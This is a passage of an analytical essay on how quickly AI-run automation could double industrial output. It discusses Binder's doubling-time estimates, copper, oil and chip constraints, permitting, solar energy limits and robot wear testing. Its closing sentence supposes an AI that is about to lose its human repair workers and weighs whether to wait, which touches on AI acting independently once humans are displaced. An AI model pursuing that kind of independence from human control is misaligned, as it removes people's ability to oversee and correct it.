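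Material shortages would slow this growth but probably not stop it. Doubling the stock of buildings and machines would take roughly as much copper as people have ever mined, and ore is now about 0.5% copper, down from 2% in 1900. But mining is only about 1% of output, so even large increases in its cost would matter little, and aluminium can replace copper in many uses. Oil is a bigger problem, because building an economy four times as large with current methods would use up most of the reserves. Binder estimates that switching to solar panels, batteries and nuclear power would make the doubling time closer to two years than one.

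He gets a doubling time of 1.2 years, assuming average delays of one month for equipment and six months for buildings, more expensive mining, and factories running as intensively as they would in a national emergency. People would also want to consume some of the output, and if they consumed half, doubling would take about 20 months.

The first doubling would take much longer. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2* models the transition from today's US economy, which makes a lot of consumer goods and services but too little machinery and raw metal for such rapid growth. Binder expects electricity generation to take about four years to double, then about two more to double again. A one-year doubling time therefore applies only after the economy has spent several years building the right factories.

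Computer chips are the most disputed part of his model. One reader of Part 1 argued that advanced chipmaking is so complex and slow to expand that it could hold back everything else, if not during the first doubling, then perhaps after several. Binder replied that chips are a small part of the equipment an automated economy needs and that higher spending could make up for slow construction, but he acknowledged he hadn't investigated this in detail. The objection seems especially important for AI, which needs chips to run copies of itself as well as to control robots.

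All of Binder's figures also assume that AI can already do the work. He thinks this would follow fairly easily from AI that could do any remote job, because people have operated machines remotely for decades. Lee and Brooks would disagree that current hardware is so close to being good enough. The person who reposted Moorhouse's (2026) interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, on the Effective Altruism Forum commented that Binder's work shows an industrial explosion is possible but shows "very little about its likelihood". That seems right. Given Binder's work, a shortage of raw materials is a weak reason to expect decades of delay, but the work can't show when robots will be able to replace a pump.

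### Which delays more AI could shorten

More AI labour would help most where skilled people are scarce. Millions of AIs could compare thousands of designs for robot joints, plan factories, write control software and find new suppliers. If robots' main problem is software, as Cotra suspects, this work could mean there are enough capable robots years sooner.

AI could also shorten construction, but only up to a point. A new Western factory takes more than two years to build and a Chinese one takes six to nine months, which suggests that better organisation can save a lot of time. Below six months, physical steps become harder to avoid. Heavy equipment has to arrive by ship or lorry, concrete needs weeks to reach full strength, and the factory that makes a specialised machine may itself have to expand first.

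Some delays depend on people's decisions. An AI could prepare an application for a new mine overnight, but officials might still take years to approve it, and local residents might go to court. Binder doubts that regulation would stop an industrial explosion, because the factories could move to whichever state or country allowed them. This argument applies less to mines, which have to be built where the ore is.

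Energy limits the later stages. Forethought thinks doubling times could eventually fall to days or weeks, since fruit flies multiply in days and rats in about six weeks. A reader of Forethought's note replied that a solar-powered factory couldn't double that fast. If solar panels take a year to generate the energy used to make them, an economy that relies on them needs at least about eight months to double, however intelligent its managers are. AI might design panels that take less energy to make, but it would have to build the first ones with existing methods.

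Testing for wear may be the hardest delay to remove. Engineers can run a thousand joints at once, under heavier loads than normal, and find many faults within weeks. They might still miss a seal that slowly hardens or a lubricant that breaks down with age. The only direct way to show that a robot lasts three years is to test it for three years. A company can sell robots before it knows about age-related faults and replace the ones that fail, but an AI about to lose its human repair workers would have much more reason to wait.
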